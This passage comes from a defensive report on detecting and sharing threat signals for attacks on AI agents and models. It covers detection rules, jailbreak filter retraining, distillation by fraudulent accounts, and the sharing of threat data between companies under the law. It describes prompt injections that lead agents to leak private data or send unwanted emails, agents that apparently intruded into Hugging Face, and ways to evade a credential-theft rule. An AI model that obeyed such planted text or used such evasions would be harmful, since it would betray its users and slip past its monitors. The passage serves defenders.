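CREDENTIAL_FILES = cloud keys, server login keys, browser passwords
KNOWN = destinations that any of our machines contacted
        in the 90 days before this session

for each process P that an agent started, directly or indirectly:
    if P opens a file in CREDENTIAL_FILES
    and within 10 minutes P, or another process from the same
        agent session, contacts a destination D
    and D is not in KNOWN:
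        raise an alarm showing the user, the session, the file, D
        and what the agent had read beforehand
```

A narrower version would describe only the theft that the analyst saw:

```
if a process that Claude Code started opens ~/.aws/credentials
and the same process contacts files.thief.example within 60 seconds:
    raise an alarm
```

A broader version would drop the destination altogether:

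```
if any process that an agent started opens a file in CREDENTIAL_FILES:
    raise an alarm
```

The table shows how the three versions would handle some later events.

| Event | Narrower rule | Main rule | Broader rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief repeats the attack a week later with the same address | Alarm | Missed, unless someone has removed the address from KNOWN | Alarm |
| The thief switches to a new address | Missed | Alarm | Alarm |
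| The thief sends the key out through GitHub, which the company uses daily | Missed | Missed | Alarm |
| The thief takes a key from the program's memory and opens no file | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| An agent logs in to the company's usual cloud service | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| An agent logs in to a service that the company adopted today | No alarm | False alarm | False alarm |

Like other first-time rules, the main rule stops alerting on something once it has appeared before. The thief's address appeared in the original theft, so the main rule won't alert if it appears again. The narrower rule covers this gap, which is a good reason to run both for a while.

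The broader rule would probably fire constantly on developers' machines, because coding agents routinely read credentials to log in for their users. On a server whose agent never needs to open a credential file, the same rule might fire rarely and be very useful. A company could therefore treat a match as an alarm on such servers and as one weak signal among several elsewhere.

A thief who knows the main rule can evade it by waiting eleven minutes before sending the key, or by having the system's scheduler send it outside the agent's session. Elastic similarly considers sequences in general useful but easier to evade than a single lasting sign of harm.

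Sending the main rule to another company is easy, but the recipient has to build the list of known destinations from its own history, which may mean an initial period with many false alerts. The recipient also has to record file reads and which agent started which process. Without those records the rule never fires, and the recipient could easily take the lack of alerts as a sign that it is safe.

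### Elastic's rules for the Hugging Face intrusion

Elastic listed the rules that its customers could already switch on for each stage of the July intrusion. The table gives one example per stage. Kubernetes is the system that ran Hugging Face's containers.

| Stage | What the agents did | Elastic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Ran code hidden in a dataset on a machine that processes datasets | Suspicious Child Execution via Web Server |
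| Collecting credentials | Gathered cloud and cluster secrets | Environment Variable Secret Collection |
| Using the credentials | Read further secrets through Kubernetes | Kubernetes Rapid Secret GET Activity Against Multiple Objects |
| Staying in control | Sent traffic through public file-sharing and text-sharing services | DNS Request to Suspicious File Upload/Download Service |

For the third stage alone, Elastic lists 17 rules for Kubernetes and five for Amazon's cloud. Two of its other rules, "GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files" and "GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain", resemble the two halves of the worked example.

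Elastic recommends building rules around outcomes rather than the names of tools. It identifies four outcomes that recur in this intrusion and similar ones:

- A program that handles outside data starts a command shell or a downloader.
- A process collects credentials.
- Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way.
- A new or AI-related program contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding data.

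The July intrusion shows why program names are an unreliable way to detect attacks. The attackers' code ran inside Hugging Face's own dataset program, under that program's name and account. A search for known hacking tools might have found nothing, and an exemption for trusted programs would have applied to the attackers' code too.

Agent names wouldn't have helped either. OpenAI's agents ran on machines outside Hugging Face, so the commands they ran inside its systems traced back to a dataset program rather than an agent installed there. The example rule would have missed those commands because it checks only processes that an agent started. To catch them, a company would have to add every program that opens untrusted files to the rule, and Elastic recommends making a list of these programs.

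Elastic suggests reducing noise by considering which process started an action and what the machine is for. For example, a company might silence alerts about repeated package installations on machines that build software. However, Elastic recommends leaving alerts on for the four outcomes even when the parent process is an approved agent or coding assistant. This is sound advice against a hijacked agent, but harmless coding agents produce some of the same outcomes, and Elastic doesn't say how many alerts its rules would raise on a normal working day.

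Elastic replayed the intrusion using public reports and mock data, then ran the result through Attack Discovery, a feature that uses language models to group alerts into a sequence. The replay illustrates how the feature could group alerts from an attack whose course Elastic already knew. It doesn't establish which rules would have fired on Hugging Face's real records, how early they would have fired, or how many harmless alerts would have appeared alongside them.

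A rule that alerts when the dataset program starts a shell might have missed the first stage of the attack. The agents had two ways into the program. One ran their code, but the other only made the program return the contents of local files, including secrets. That required no new process, so it would not have triggered the rule.

Elastic says it doesn't claim to cover every variant the agents tried, or agents built to evade its rules. A stronger test would run the published attack steps against a copy of the dataset program while it handles ordinary jobs, and count detections and false alarms.

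### ATT&CK and ATLAS

Elastic labelled the stages of the intrusion with codes from two public catalogues, ATT&CK and ATLAS, so users of other products can look up the methods. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains both. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Both separate tactics (an attacker's aims) from techniques (the ways of achieving them). Eight of the eleven technique entries Elastic chose come from ATT&CK, so most of the intrusion can be described in terms that security teams already use.

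ATT&CK now gives defenders more guidance on detection to go with its technique codes, which don't detect anything by themselves. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reports that the biggest changes in version 18 concerned defence. That version introduced detection strategies, with separate analytics for each type of system. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics for company systems in version 20, released on 13 October 2026. That is almost one strategy for each of its 706 techniques and sub-techniques. Security teams still have to adapt these strategies and analytics to their own logs.

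ATT&CK was slow to cover what agents add to an attack. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives the example of a state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code to try to break into targets around the world with little human involvement. The operation used 30 ATT&CK techniques across 13 tactics, comparable to many attackers whom Anthropic rated medium risk. But a second Anthropic account gives it the maximum risk score of 100, because an agent linked the stages together.

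A person who spends a month on an intrusion and an agent that finishes it overnight could use identical techniques, so a list of techniques can't distinguish them. In June 2026, ATT&CK still had no technique for using AI to choose and run the steps of an attack. Version 20 added techniques that focus on AI or depend on it, which should narrow this gap.

ATLAS added techniques involving agents earlier. Zenity, whose researchers attacked Salesforce's agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques. The additions in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) include stealing credentials from an agent's configuration and "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". The second fits the GitHub theft, in which the agent published the user's salary through an approved tool.

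Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with companies including Microsoft and CrowdStrike helped to update ATLAS with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. ATLAS now has monthly releases, and users can filter its techniques by maturity to separate emerging threats from established ones. The project also drafted playbooks for staging attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. These could help with testing, since most teams have only the attacks they invent themselves.

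A catalogue can also help a team decide which rule to write first. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attack patterns involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoints", the techniques that attackers rely on. A rule for a chokepoint may catch several attacks that otherwise have little in common.

### Sigma and patterns for prompts

Companies that use different monitoring products also need a way to exchange the rules themselves. Sigma is an open text format for rules that search logs. A Sigma rule specifies the type of log, the fields and values to search for, and how to combine them. It can also list the matching ATT&CK techniques and the known causes of false alarms. A converter translates the rule into the query language of a particular product.

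The broader credential rule would be fairly easy to write in Sigma if the logs identify the agent behind each process. The main rule is harder because, although Sigma can require one event to follow another within a set time, the 90-day history of destinations would usually have to come from the monitoring product.

Sigma is a rule format, not a catalogue of methods, so its coverage of agents depends on which logs people can write rules for. Rules about files and processes apply to commands an agent runs on a computer, just as they apply to any other program's. Rules about tool calls will be much less portable until agent frameworks agree on shared field names, such as OpenTelemetry's.

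A rule about logs also can't easily recognise a malicious prompt that an attacker has reworded. For malicious files, analysts have long exchanged patterns in a format called YARA. NOVA, an open-source project that Thomas Roccia released in 2025, applies a similar idea to prompts. It can combine keywords, similarity of meaning and a question to a language model. In simplified form, an invented pattern for the planted issue in the GitHub theft could be:

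```
words:    "all the author's repositories"
meaning:  similar to "collect private information and publish it"
question: "Does this text tell the reader to publish data found elsewhere?"
match if: words, or (meaning and question)
```

Checking keywords takes little compute but misses paraphrases. Comparing meaning catches some paraphrases, but also flags an honest request to publish a summary of several projects. Asking a model can separate more of these cases, but it requires a model call for each text, and the text may manipulate the model judging it.

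These patterns cover agents only if the company checks the web pages, issues and files its agents read, as well as what users type. Even then, a match shows that an attacker tried to give the agent instructions, not that the agent followed them. Publishing a pattern can also expose a customer's words, which fingerprints are meant to prevent.

### Retraining a filter from a few examples

Defenders can also retrain the filter on the attack instead of writing a pattern. Most published tests concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce material it would normally refuse. In a jailbreak the attacker is usually the user, whereas in a prompt injection the user may be the victim.

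*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed this approach after attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of their release. A company would look for successful jailbreaks and quickly learn to block similar prompts, instead of trying to build a filter that stops every jailbreak. It has only a few examples at that stage, so it uses a language model to generate more. The model summarises the strategy behind an observed jailbreak and writes variants that ask for other harmful things. The company then trains its filter on the variants together with ordinary prompts.

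Peng and colleagues tested five defences against six attack strategies, with 1,000 attempts at writing variants for each strategy. Retraining the filter worked best. After one observed example of each strategy, it cut the attacks' success rate by 99.6% on new prompts that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions. Across both kinds of prompt, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the filter was retrained without the variants and about 1.3% of the time when it was retrained with them.

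Another defence used a model to write text-matching patterns. It also did very well against the observed strategies, but lost much more of its effectiveness when the attacks changed. The same trade-off applies to the narrower credential rule.

The altered attacks closely resembled the originals. For instance, one strategy encoded its requests in simple ciphers, and its altered version used Morse code. The results show that a filter can generalise within a family of attacks, but not that it will recognise a new family. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the company could identify successful jailbreaks after they happened, and they warned that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can cause serious damage.

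In a May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic tried the approach on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break its filters. It split the prompts by date, trained a filter on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date is closer to real use than splitting at random, although both halves came from the same testing programme.

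The new filter took 30 to 40 minutes to build and one to two hours to evaluate, but deploying it could take days. False positives on one set of advanced biology questions also rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected more harmless biology examples to mostly fix this.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) also tried to automate the discovery of new jailbreaks. Their filter measures how far each prompt is from its training data and retrains on those that are too far away. It identified 95.5% of jailbreaks of kinds it had not trained on, and needed a median of two training updates to reach its best defence against a new attack. But the method relies on new threats looking unusual, so it may miss harmful requests written in ordinary language.

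OpenAI applies a similar loop to prompt injection against agents. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its browser agent. The model tries each injection in a simulator, examines the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection. In one example, it planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

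OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that had succeeded, released the new version to all Atlas users, and used the recorded attacks to look for ways to improve its monitoring. It can use the same process for techniques from real attackers. This example is the closest of these to the agent attacks in question, but OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the retraining.

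The most detailed account of such a loop in daily use is *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese security company Sangfor. The company's staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless. For a new harmful topic, the harmless samples cover the same subject, because the filter might otherwise learn to block every mention of it. For instance, a request for gambling tips is paired with a sample that discourages gambling.

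The system keeps all the samples that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the rest. It then retrains and tests the filter. A new version can be deployed only if its F1 score is at least 0.95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 0.05 on any earlier threat.

From April to June 2026, this process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the sample-writing models handled poorly. The researchers examined six of the threats in detail. Each took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In a role-play test, retraining the filter also reduced the share of harmless prompts it wrongly blocked from 67% to 1.7%.

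AdaptiveGuard did much worse than Sangfor's retrained filter on false claims about territorial sovereignty, scoring 0.19 against 0.99. It never started learning from these prompts because nothing about their form looked unusual. Sangfor's system compares the meaning of each conversation with its ten nearest training examples, and alerts staff when at least 30 unfamiliar conversations form a cluster. A rare threat could therefore be missed unless a customer or researcher reports it.

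The 16 to 24 hours therefore begin when staff confirm a threat, and exclude the time it went unnoticed. The filter also handles only single requests or exchanges, so it wouldn't detect an attack that takes place over a long agent session.

Fast retraining creates a risk because attackers can corrupt a filter through the examples it learns from, as Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison*. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step partly to make such attacks harder.

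Sangfor's retrained filter mainly protects Sangfor's customers, but Ming and colleagues also released nine test sets covering the six threats. Other companies can use the test sets to check whether their own filters miss the same attacks, without adopting Sangfor's filter or its definition of normal traffic.

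## Who shares signals of attacks on AI systems, and under what rules?

Sangfor could retrain its filter because it could read its own customers' conversations. A company that uses a different filter would learn about the same attack only if it was attacked too or if Sangfor warned it. How many organisations receive a warning depends on who can see the attack, and on whether sharing it is legal, allowed by their contracts and in their own interests.

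### What each position reveals

| Position | What it can see | What it usually can't see | How it can pass on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform operator, such as Salesforce | Agents' tool calls and data access across its tenants | What agents do on other platforms | Switch on a new detection for every tenant |
| Security vendor, such as Sophos | Programs, files and network traffic on customers' machines | Work that agents do on remote services | Update the rules in its product, or publish them |
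| Model developer, such as Anthropic | Prompts, replies and requested tool calls across its accounts | What the tools really did, and accounts with other developers | Ban accounts, retrain models, send indicators to others |
| Body that links companies | Whatever its members submit | Everything else | Circulate it to members |

Suppose the attacker in the GitHub theft had filed the same issue in 500 public repositories. Each owner would have seen one odd bug report, but GitHub could have counted all 500. A model developer could have noticed many agents running on its own model read the same text and then open private repositories, while a security vendor might have noticed nothing.

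Platform operators and vendors can turn an attack on one customer into a detection rule that protects all of them, without showing any customer another's records. An organisation that links companies can't do this, because it doesn't run its members' detectors.

### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

Some attacks can't be detected by examining any one account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its Claude models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude and doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

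| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
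| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

The three figures add up to about 16.6 million, which fits Anthropic's total of "over 16 million". MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%.

The total works out to about 690 exchanges for each of the 24,000 accounts. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months that would be fewer than eight exchanges a day, too few to stand out against any baseline for a single account. Some accounts were much busier, though. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

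The prompts looked harmless too. Anthropic's example is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights supported by complete reasoning, which many honest customers might want. Such prompts were suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

A rough calculation shows why the developer's position matters. Suppose a developer has a million active accounts, and on a normal day one in 100,000 sends a prompt built on a particular template. The developer expects about ten such accounts. If 400 turn up, chance can't explain the increase, but a popular tutorial could, because its readers would all copy the same template on the same day. The shared payment methods and coordinated timing are important because they help rule out a tutorial, whose readers wouldn't be paying with one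 another's cards.

Linking the accounts is also easier than identifying who was behind them. The companies allegedly bought access through proxy services, which resell Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Two accounts that share an internet address might therefore have only a reseller in common. Anthropic used addresses, request metadata and infrastructure to identify the companies, and in some cases also relied on industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

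Anthropic expresses high confidence in all three attributions but hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the claims. It competes with the three companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly when its article appeared. Even if every figure were correct, that wouldn't settle the dispute Fortune described over the line between theft and standard industry practice.

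Anthropic has shared technical indicators from the case with other AI developers, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", but it doesn't say how many, or whether any recipient used them to find new accounts. The indicators would probably have to arrive quickly to be useful, because the network replaced banned accounts with new ones, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

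Anthropic's view across accounts was also incomplete, because the proxy networks spread their traffic over both its own service and outside cloud platforms. A cloud provider might therefore hold records that Anthropic needed. Sharing the indicators with cloud providers was probably at least as useful as sharing them with rival developers.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel between rival developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum had six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All member firms signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary.

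*FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's page on the scheme, lists three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or get unauthorised access to it, and members may share who the likely attackers are, along with cyber-threat indicators. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons. This last category has little to do with detecting attacks, so the scheme is partly for sharing information about the models themselves.

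The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information in these categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped their efforts to make their models safer. The update doesn't give the number of attacks shared or the delay between discovery and sharing, and it includes no example of a member stopping an attack because of another's warning. A participant in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

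The copying campaigns seem to have made the Forum more active. A commentary, *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share detection methods and information about accounts that broke their terms. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement in February that it was sharing indicators with other labs.

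Membership limits what the Forum can do. Hugging Face isn't one of the six member firms, so in July the Forum would have linked OpenAI to Google or Anthropic but not to the company OpenAI's agents were breaking into. Salesforce isn't a member either, and neither are the companies that only use agents, where many of the attacks happen.

### What the US government does in practice

Companies in other industries often exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, for their sector. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office. Seven months later, the CISA official Nick Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" about the centre and knew of no completion date,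 according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

IT-ISAC, the centre for the information technology sector, argued against building a new body in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Its position seems reasonable for attacks that reach ordinary companies through their agents, because those companies' security teams already belong to existing centres and most steps of an attack such as July's are familiar. It's less convincing for jailbreaks and copying campaigns, which concern only a handful of developers.

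CISA mainly offers guidance and a place to send reports. In January 2025, it published a playbook with government and industry partners on how AI developers and users can voluntarily share information about incidents. It has since played a smaller role in federal AI policy than one might expect. In *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, Geller (2026) reported in November that public discussions of the White House's AI task force had left CISA out, and that experts thought this could hamper the agency's work with operators of critical infrastructure.

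Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control over frontier models in the White House accord of September 2026: monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these requires a company to warn another about an attack, though the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might one day cover threat signals. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five subsequent deadlines in December and January and notes that the pledges remain voluntary. The deadlines cover teams, auditors, controls and board reviews, and don't require companies to warn each other either.

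Under the task force's plans for incident reporting, the defence official Emil Michael is to build a system through which AI developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan's earlier article, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the task force also discussed, on 12 November, how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. No rule has come out of these discussions yet.

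A report to the government protects another company only if an official passes it on in time. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief treats incident reporting and information sharing as separate activities for a similar reason, and describes sharing as an informal, continuing exchange shaped by what both sides find useful. By contrast, the task force's leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". A company that expects blame may share only what it is required to report.

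Unlike these schemes, a federal group that the administration announced in July 2026 deals with flaws that AI systems find in ordinary software, rather than attacks on AI. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that AI developers and providers of essential services would share these flaws through the group. The announcement followed a June executive order that Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises as promoting voluntary cooperation with developers of frontier models.

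### How much does sharing add?

The best measurements come from ordinary threat feeds, which are lists of indicators that companies buy or download. In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li and colleagues compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of malicious file hashes. One of their measures was the share of feed A's indicators that feed B lacks:

share missing from B = indicators in A but not in B ÷ all indicators in A

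Another measure replaced B with all the other feeds combined, which shows how much would be lost if A closed. Other measures were how much later one feed listed an indicator than another, and how much of an independently observed set of attackers each feed covered.

Most addresses appeared in only one feed. Li and colleagues compared the feeds with scanning activity recorded by a large independent sensor and found that most feeds listed fewer than 2% of the scanning addresses.

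Bouwman and colleagues found much the same with expensive feeds in *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), which compared two leading commercial vendors. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors tracked, only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators overlapped on average, and the shared indicators reached one vendor about a month after the other.

Low overlap between feeds means that each adds a lot that the others lack, so pooling them should help. But it also suggests that even the pool misses most attacks. The method Theodoro used to estimate unrecorded actions can illustrate this. Suppose two feeds each list 1,000 indicators and have 30 in common. If they were independent samples, the total number of indicators would be about 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 30, or 33,000. The two feeds together list 1,970, or 6% of that total. Vendors with customers in different industries and countries will overlap less than independent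 samples would, so the true total is probably smaller, but the pool could still be far from complete.

There seems to be no equivalent published study of attacks on AI systems, measuring how much two developers' collections of jailbreaks overlap or how long a new injection takes to get from one collection to the other. Such a study would be harder because two companies can hold the same attack in different words, and an exact comparison would count it as two. One could instead run each company's collection against the other's filters and count how many attacks get through. The Forum's six members could do this without publishing any of the prompts.

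The evidence so far comes from a few cases. Partners' observations helped Anthropic identify who was copying its models, and OpenAI learned from matching indicators that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. In both cases, sharing helped explain an attack that somebody had already found. That is useful, but sharing schemes are usually promoted as a way to stop an attack before it reaches the next victim. Signals shared after a month's delay, like the one Bouwman and colleagues measured, would be useless against accounts that change within a day.

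### Why members may take more than they give

Suppose one of the Forum's six firms discovers an attack. If it shares what it found, it loses 3 units in staff time, legal review and embarrassment, while each of the other five gains 2 units, or 10 in total. If all six share one attack each, every firm ends up 7 units ahead (10 − 3), but a firm that stays silent while the others share ends up 10 ahead. Each firm therefore does best by staying silent, whatever the others do, but if all six do so, none of them gains anything.

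The numbers are invented. Firms that deal with one another for years can do better, because they can stop helping a member that never contributes. This works only if they can tell a member with nothing to report from one that is withholding signals. OpenAI shared nothing about its agents' message board in June 2026, most likely because its staff didn't understand what they had found.

Differences in size make the exchange more uneven. A developer with millions of accounts will see many more attacks than a small one, so it will send more warnings than it receives, even if both are willing to share. The large firm may still benefit, for instance if attackers test their methods on smaller services first. But its lawyers will see a risk in sharing, because competitors can learn from each warning which of its defences failed.

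If every member had to contribute a certain number of indicators, members could meet the quota with ones of little value. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds and found that they cared less about coverage than about saving analysts' time, which a flood of weak indicators would waste. The Frontier Model Forum's May brief instead calls for clearer frameworks and legal protections, which would reduce the 3 units a member loses by sharing in the example but wouldn't remove the advantage of staying silent.

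### A US legal shield that keeps expiring

In the United States, legal protection for sharing threat information comes mainly from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. (The Act shares the abbreviation CISA with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which exists independently of it.) The Act lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with one another or with the federal government for cybersecurity purposes, and protects them from liability when they follow its rules. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* explains that the Act also protects companies under antitrust law, which matters when direct competitors share information, and preserves legal privilege in what they share.

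The Act has lapsed several times in two years and is close to expiring again. An earlier extension had set its end date at 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*). A law approved on 2 September moved that date to 11 December. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve...*, reports that the House introduced a spending bill on 8 December that would briefly extend the Act again.

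Officials and industry broadly support a long renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and others want its protections to last until 2035. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible. He insists on adding a provision about speech to any long-term renewal (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Paul is to give up the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027, so a long renewal may become more likely.

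If the Act lapsed, sharing would still be legal, but companies would be exposed to lawsuits that the Act now blocks. Morrison Foerster considers the added risk greatest for sharing between private companies. The Act would still protect sharing that took place before the lapse. Firms want this protection because the data, as Defense One notes, often include personal or proprietary information about the people and companies an intrusion has affected. Lawyers also have to review the arrangement again with every lapse, and a warning can become outdated while they do it.

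Congress wrote the Act before anyone was attacking agents, and it fits some AI attacks better than others. Its definition of an indicator includes information needed to describe a method of defeating a security control, so a planted instruction that gets an agent to leak private files probably qualifies. It is less clear whether the copying of Claude does, because the Act excludes conduct that "solely" breaks a consumer's terms of service, and Anthropic described the campaigns as violations of its terms and regional restrictions. Anthropic could point to fraudulent accounts and business customers to make a good argument that the exclusion doesn't apply, but a company's lawyers might still hesitate before sending account details to a competitor.

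Companies also have to remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat before they share an indicator. This is simple for a stolen address, but for a 3,000-word prompt that contains an attack among a customer's own documents, it could take longer than writing a rule to detect the attack.

### European data-protection law

EU law has no equivalent protection from lawsuits, but it recognises security as a reason to use personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation process personal data for a legitimate interest, provided people's rights don't outweigh it. Under Recital 49, network and information security is such an interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires member states to ensure that companies can voluntarily exchange indicators and attackers' methods.

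A company can send only what is necessary. In the GitHub theft, another company would need the attacker's account name and some form of the planted text, but none of the stolen data. Even the attacker's details can be personal data. The EU's highest court decided in 2016 that a dynamic IP address can be personal data if the organisation holding it has legal means to identify the person.

Under the GDPR, a company that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and one that handles the data on a controller's behalf is a processor. A processor may act only on the controller's instructions. When a platform acts as a processor for its tenants, examining tenant A's records to protect tenant A fits easily within this rule. Using those records to train a detector that protects tenant B is a further purpose, and if the platform chose that purpose itself, the law may treat it as a controller,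 with a controller's duties. Platforms usually try to solve this by having tenants agree in the contract to security use of their data across the service. Whether a broad clause covers a particular use depends on its wording and on how much personal data the use needs.

A European company that sends an indicator containing personal data abroad also needs a legal basis for the transfer, such as standard contract clauses or a decision by the European Commission that the destination protects data adequately. The Commission adopted such a decision in 2023 for US companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. A sharing group with members in several countries needs a basis for each country. A file hash or a general description of a method contains no personal data and so avoids this requirement, which is another reason to share tradecraft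 where possible.

### What two developers keep

Nobody can search or share a prompt after it has been deleted, even if the law allows it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published terms for business customers using their developer interfaces that were similar for ordinary traffic but differed for suspicious traffic.

| Published terms, 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and replies | Up to 30 days in logs for monitoring abuse | Deleted within 30 days |
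| Content flagged as breaking the rules | No separate fixed period | Up to two years, and classifier scores for up to seven |
| Zero retention | By approval; leaves customers' content out of the abuse logs | By agreement; Anthropic may still keep safety classifiers' results |
| Training on business data | Not by default | Not by default |

Both companies often revise these terms, and both make exceptions for legal duties. In May 2025, for example, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case.

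These retention periods limit how useful a late warning can be. If another developer shared the fingerprint of a malicious prompt 45 days after an attack, OpenAI's ordinary logs from that day would be gone. Anthropic might still have the prompt, but only if its classifiers had flagged it at the time, and they are most likely to miss new kinds of attack. For customers with zero retention, there would never have been any logs to search. A campaign that spreads its requests over several months is also harder to trace, since the developer never holds all of them at once.

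Zero retention is still reasonable for a hospital or a law firm, but it makes the customer responsible for record-keeping. The customer can store the prompts under its own control and search them when a warning arrives. Many customers may not realise that they have this responsibility.

### Wider sharing or strict separation?

The copying case is the best argument for comparing activity across customers. No baseline of a single account would have revealed the copying, and a rule that stopped Anthropic from comparing accounts would mainly have helped the people behind it. Small companies also have reason to want sharing, because a firm with five agents may never collect enough attacks to learn from, while its platform or security vendor sees thousands.

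But the same case also shows a risk to customers, because Anthropic used request metadata to trace some accounts to individual researchers at named companies. A developer that can do this can identify any customer, including one that competes with it without copying its models, and could share what it finds with other developers. Several providers could then close an honest start-up's accounts at once because it sent many similar prompts to test its product, and the start-up would have no way to learn which provider had reported it.

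Some customers will also object to sharing alerts, even if every alert is correct. Two rival banks might use the same platform, and an alert that "a large bank" was attacked through its loan agent could reveal the victim to anyone in banking. Salesforce's rule that its security team can't read customers' prompts reflects this concern, although the company still compares behaviour across tenants.

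Organisations can probably get most of the benefit of sharing without pooling raw records. A platform can keep each tenant's data separate and share only the rules it derives from them. A developer can use payment details, timing and fingerprints to look for coordinated accounts before anyone reads a conversation. Between companies, a description of the attack method and a few indicators are usually enough. Attacks that consist entirely of text are the hardest exception, because a recipient may need something very close to the customer's own words to recognise them.

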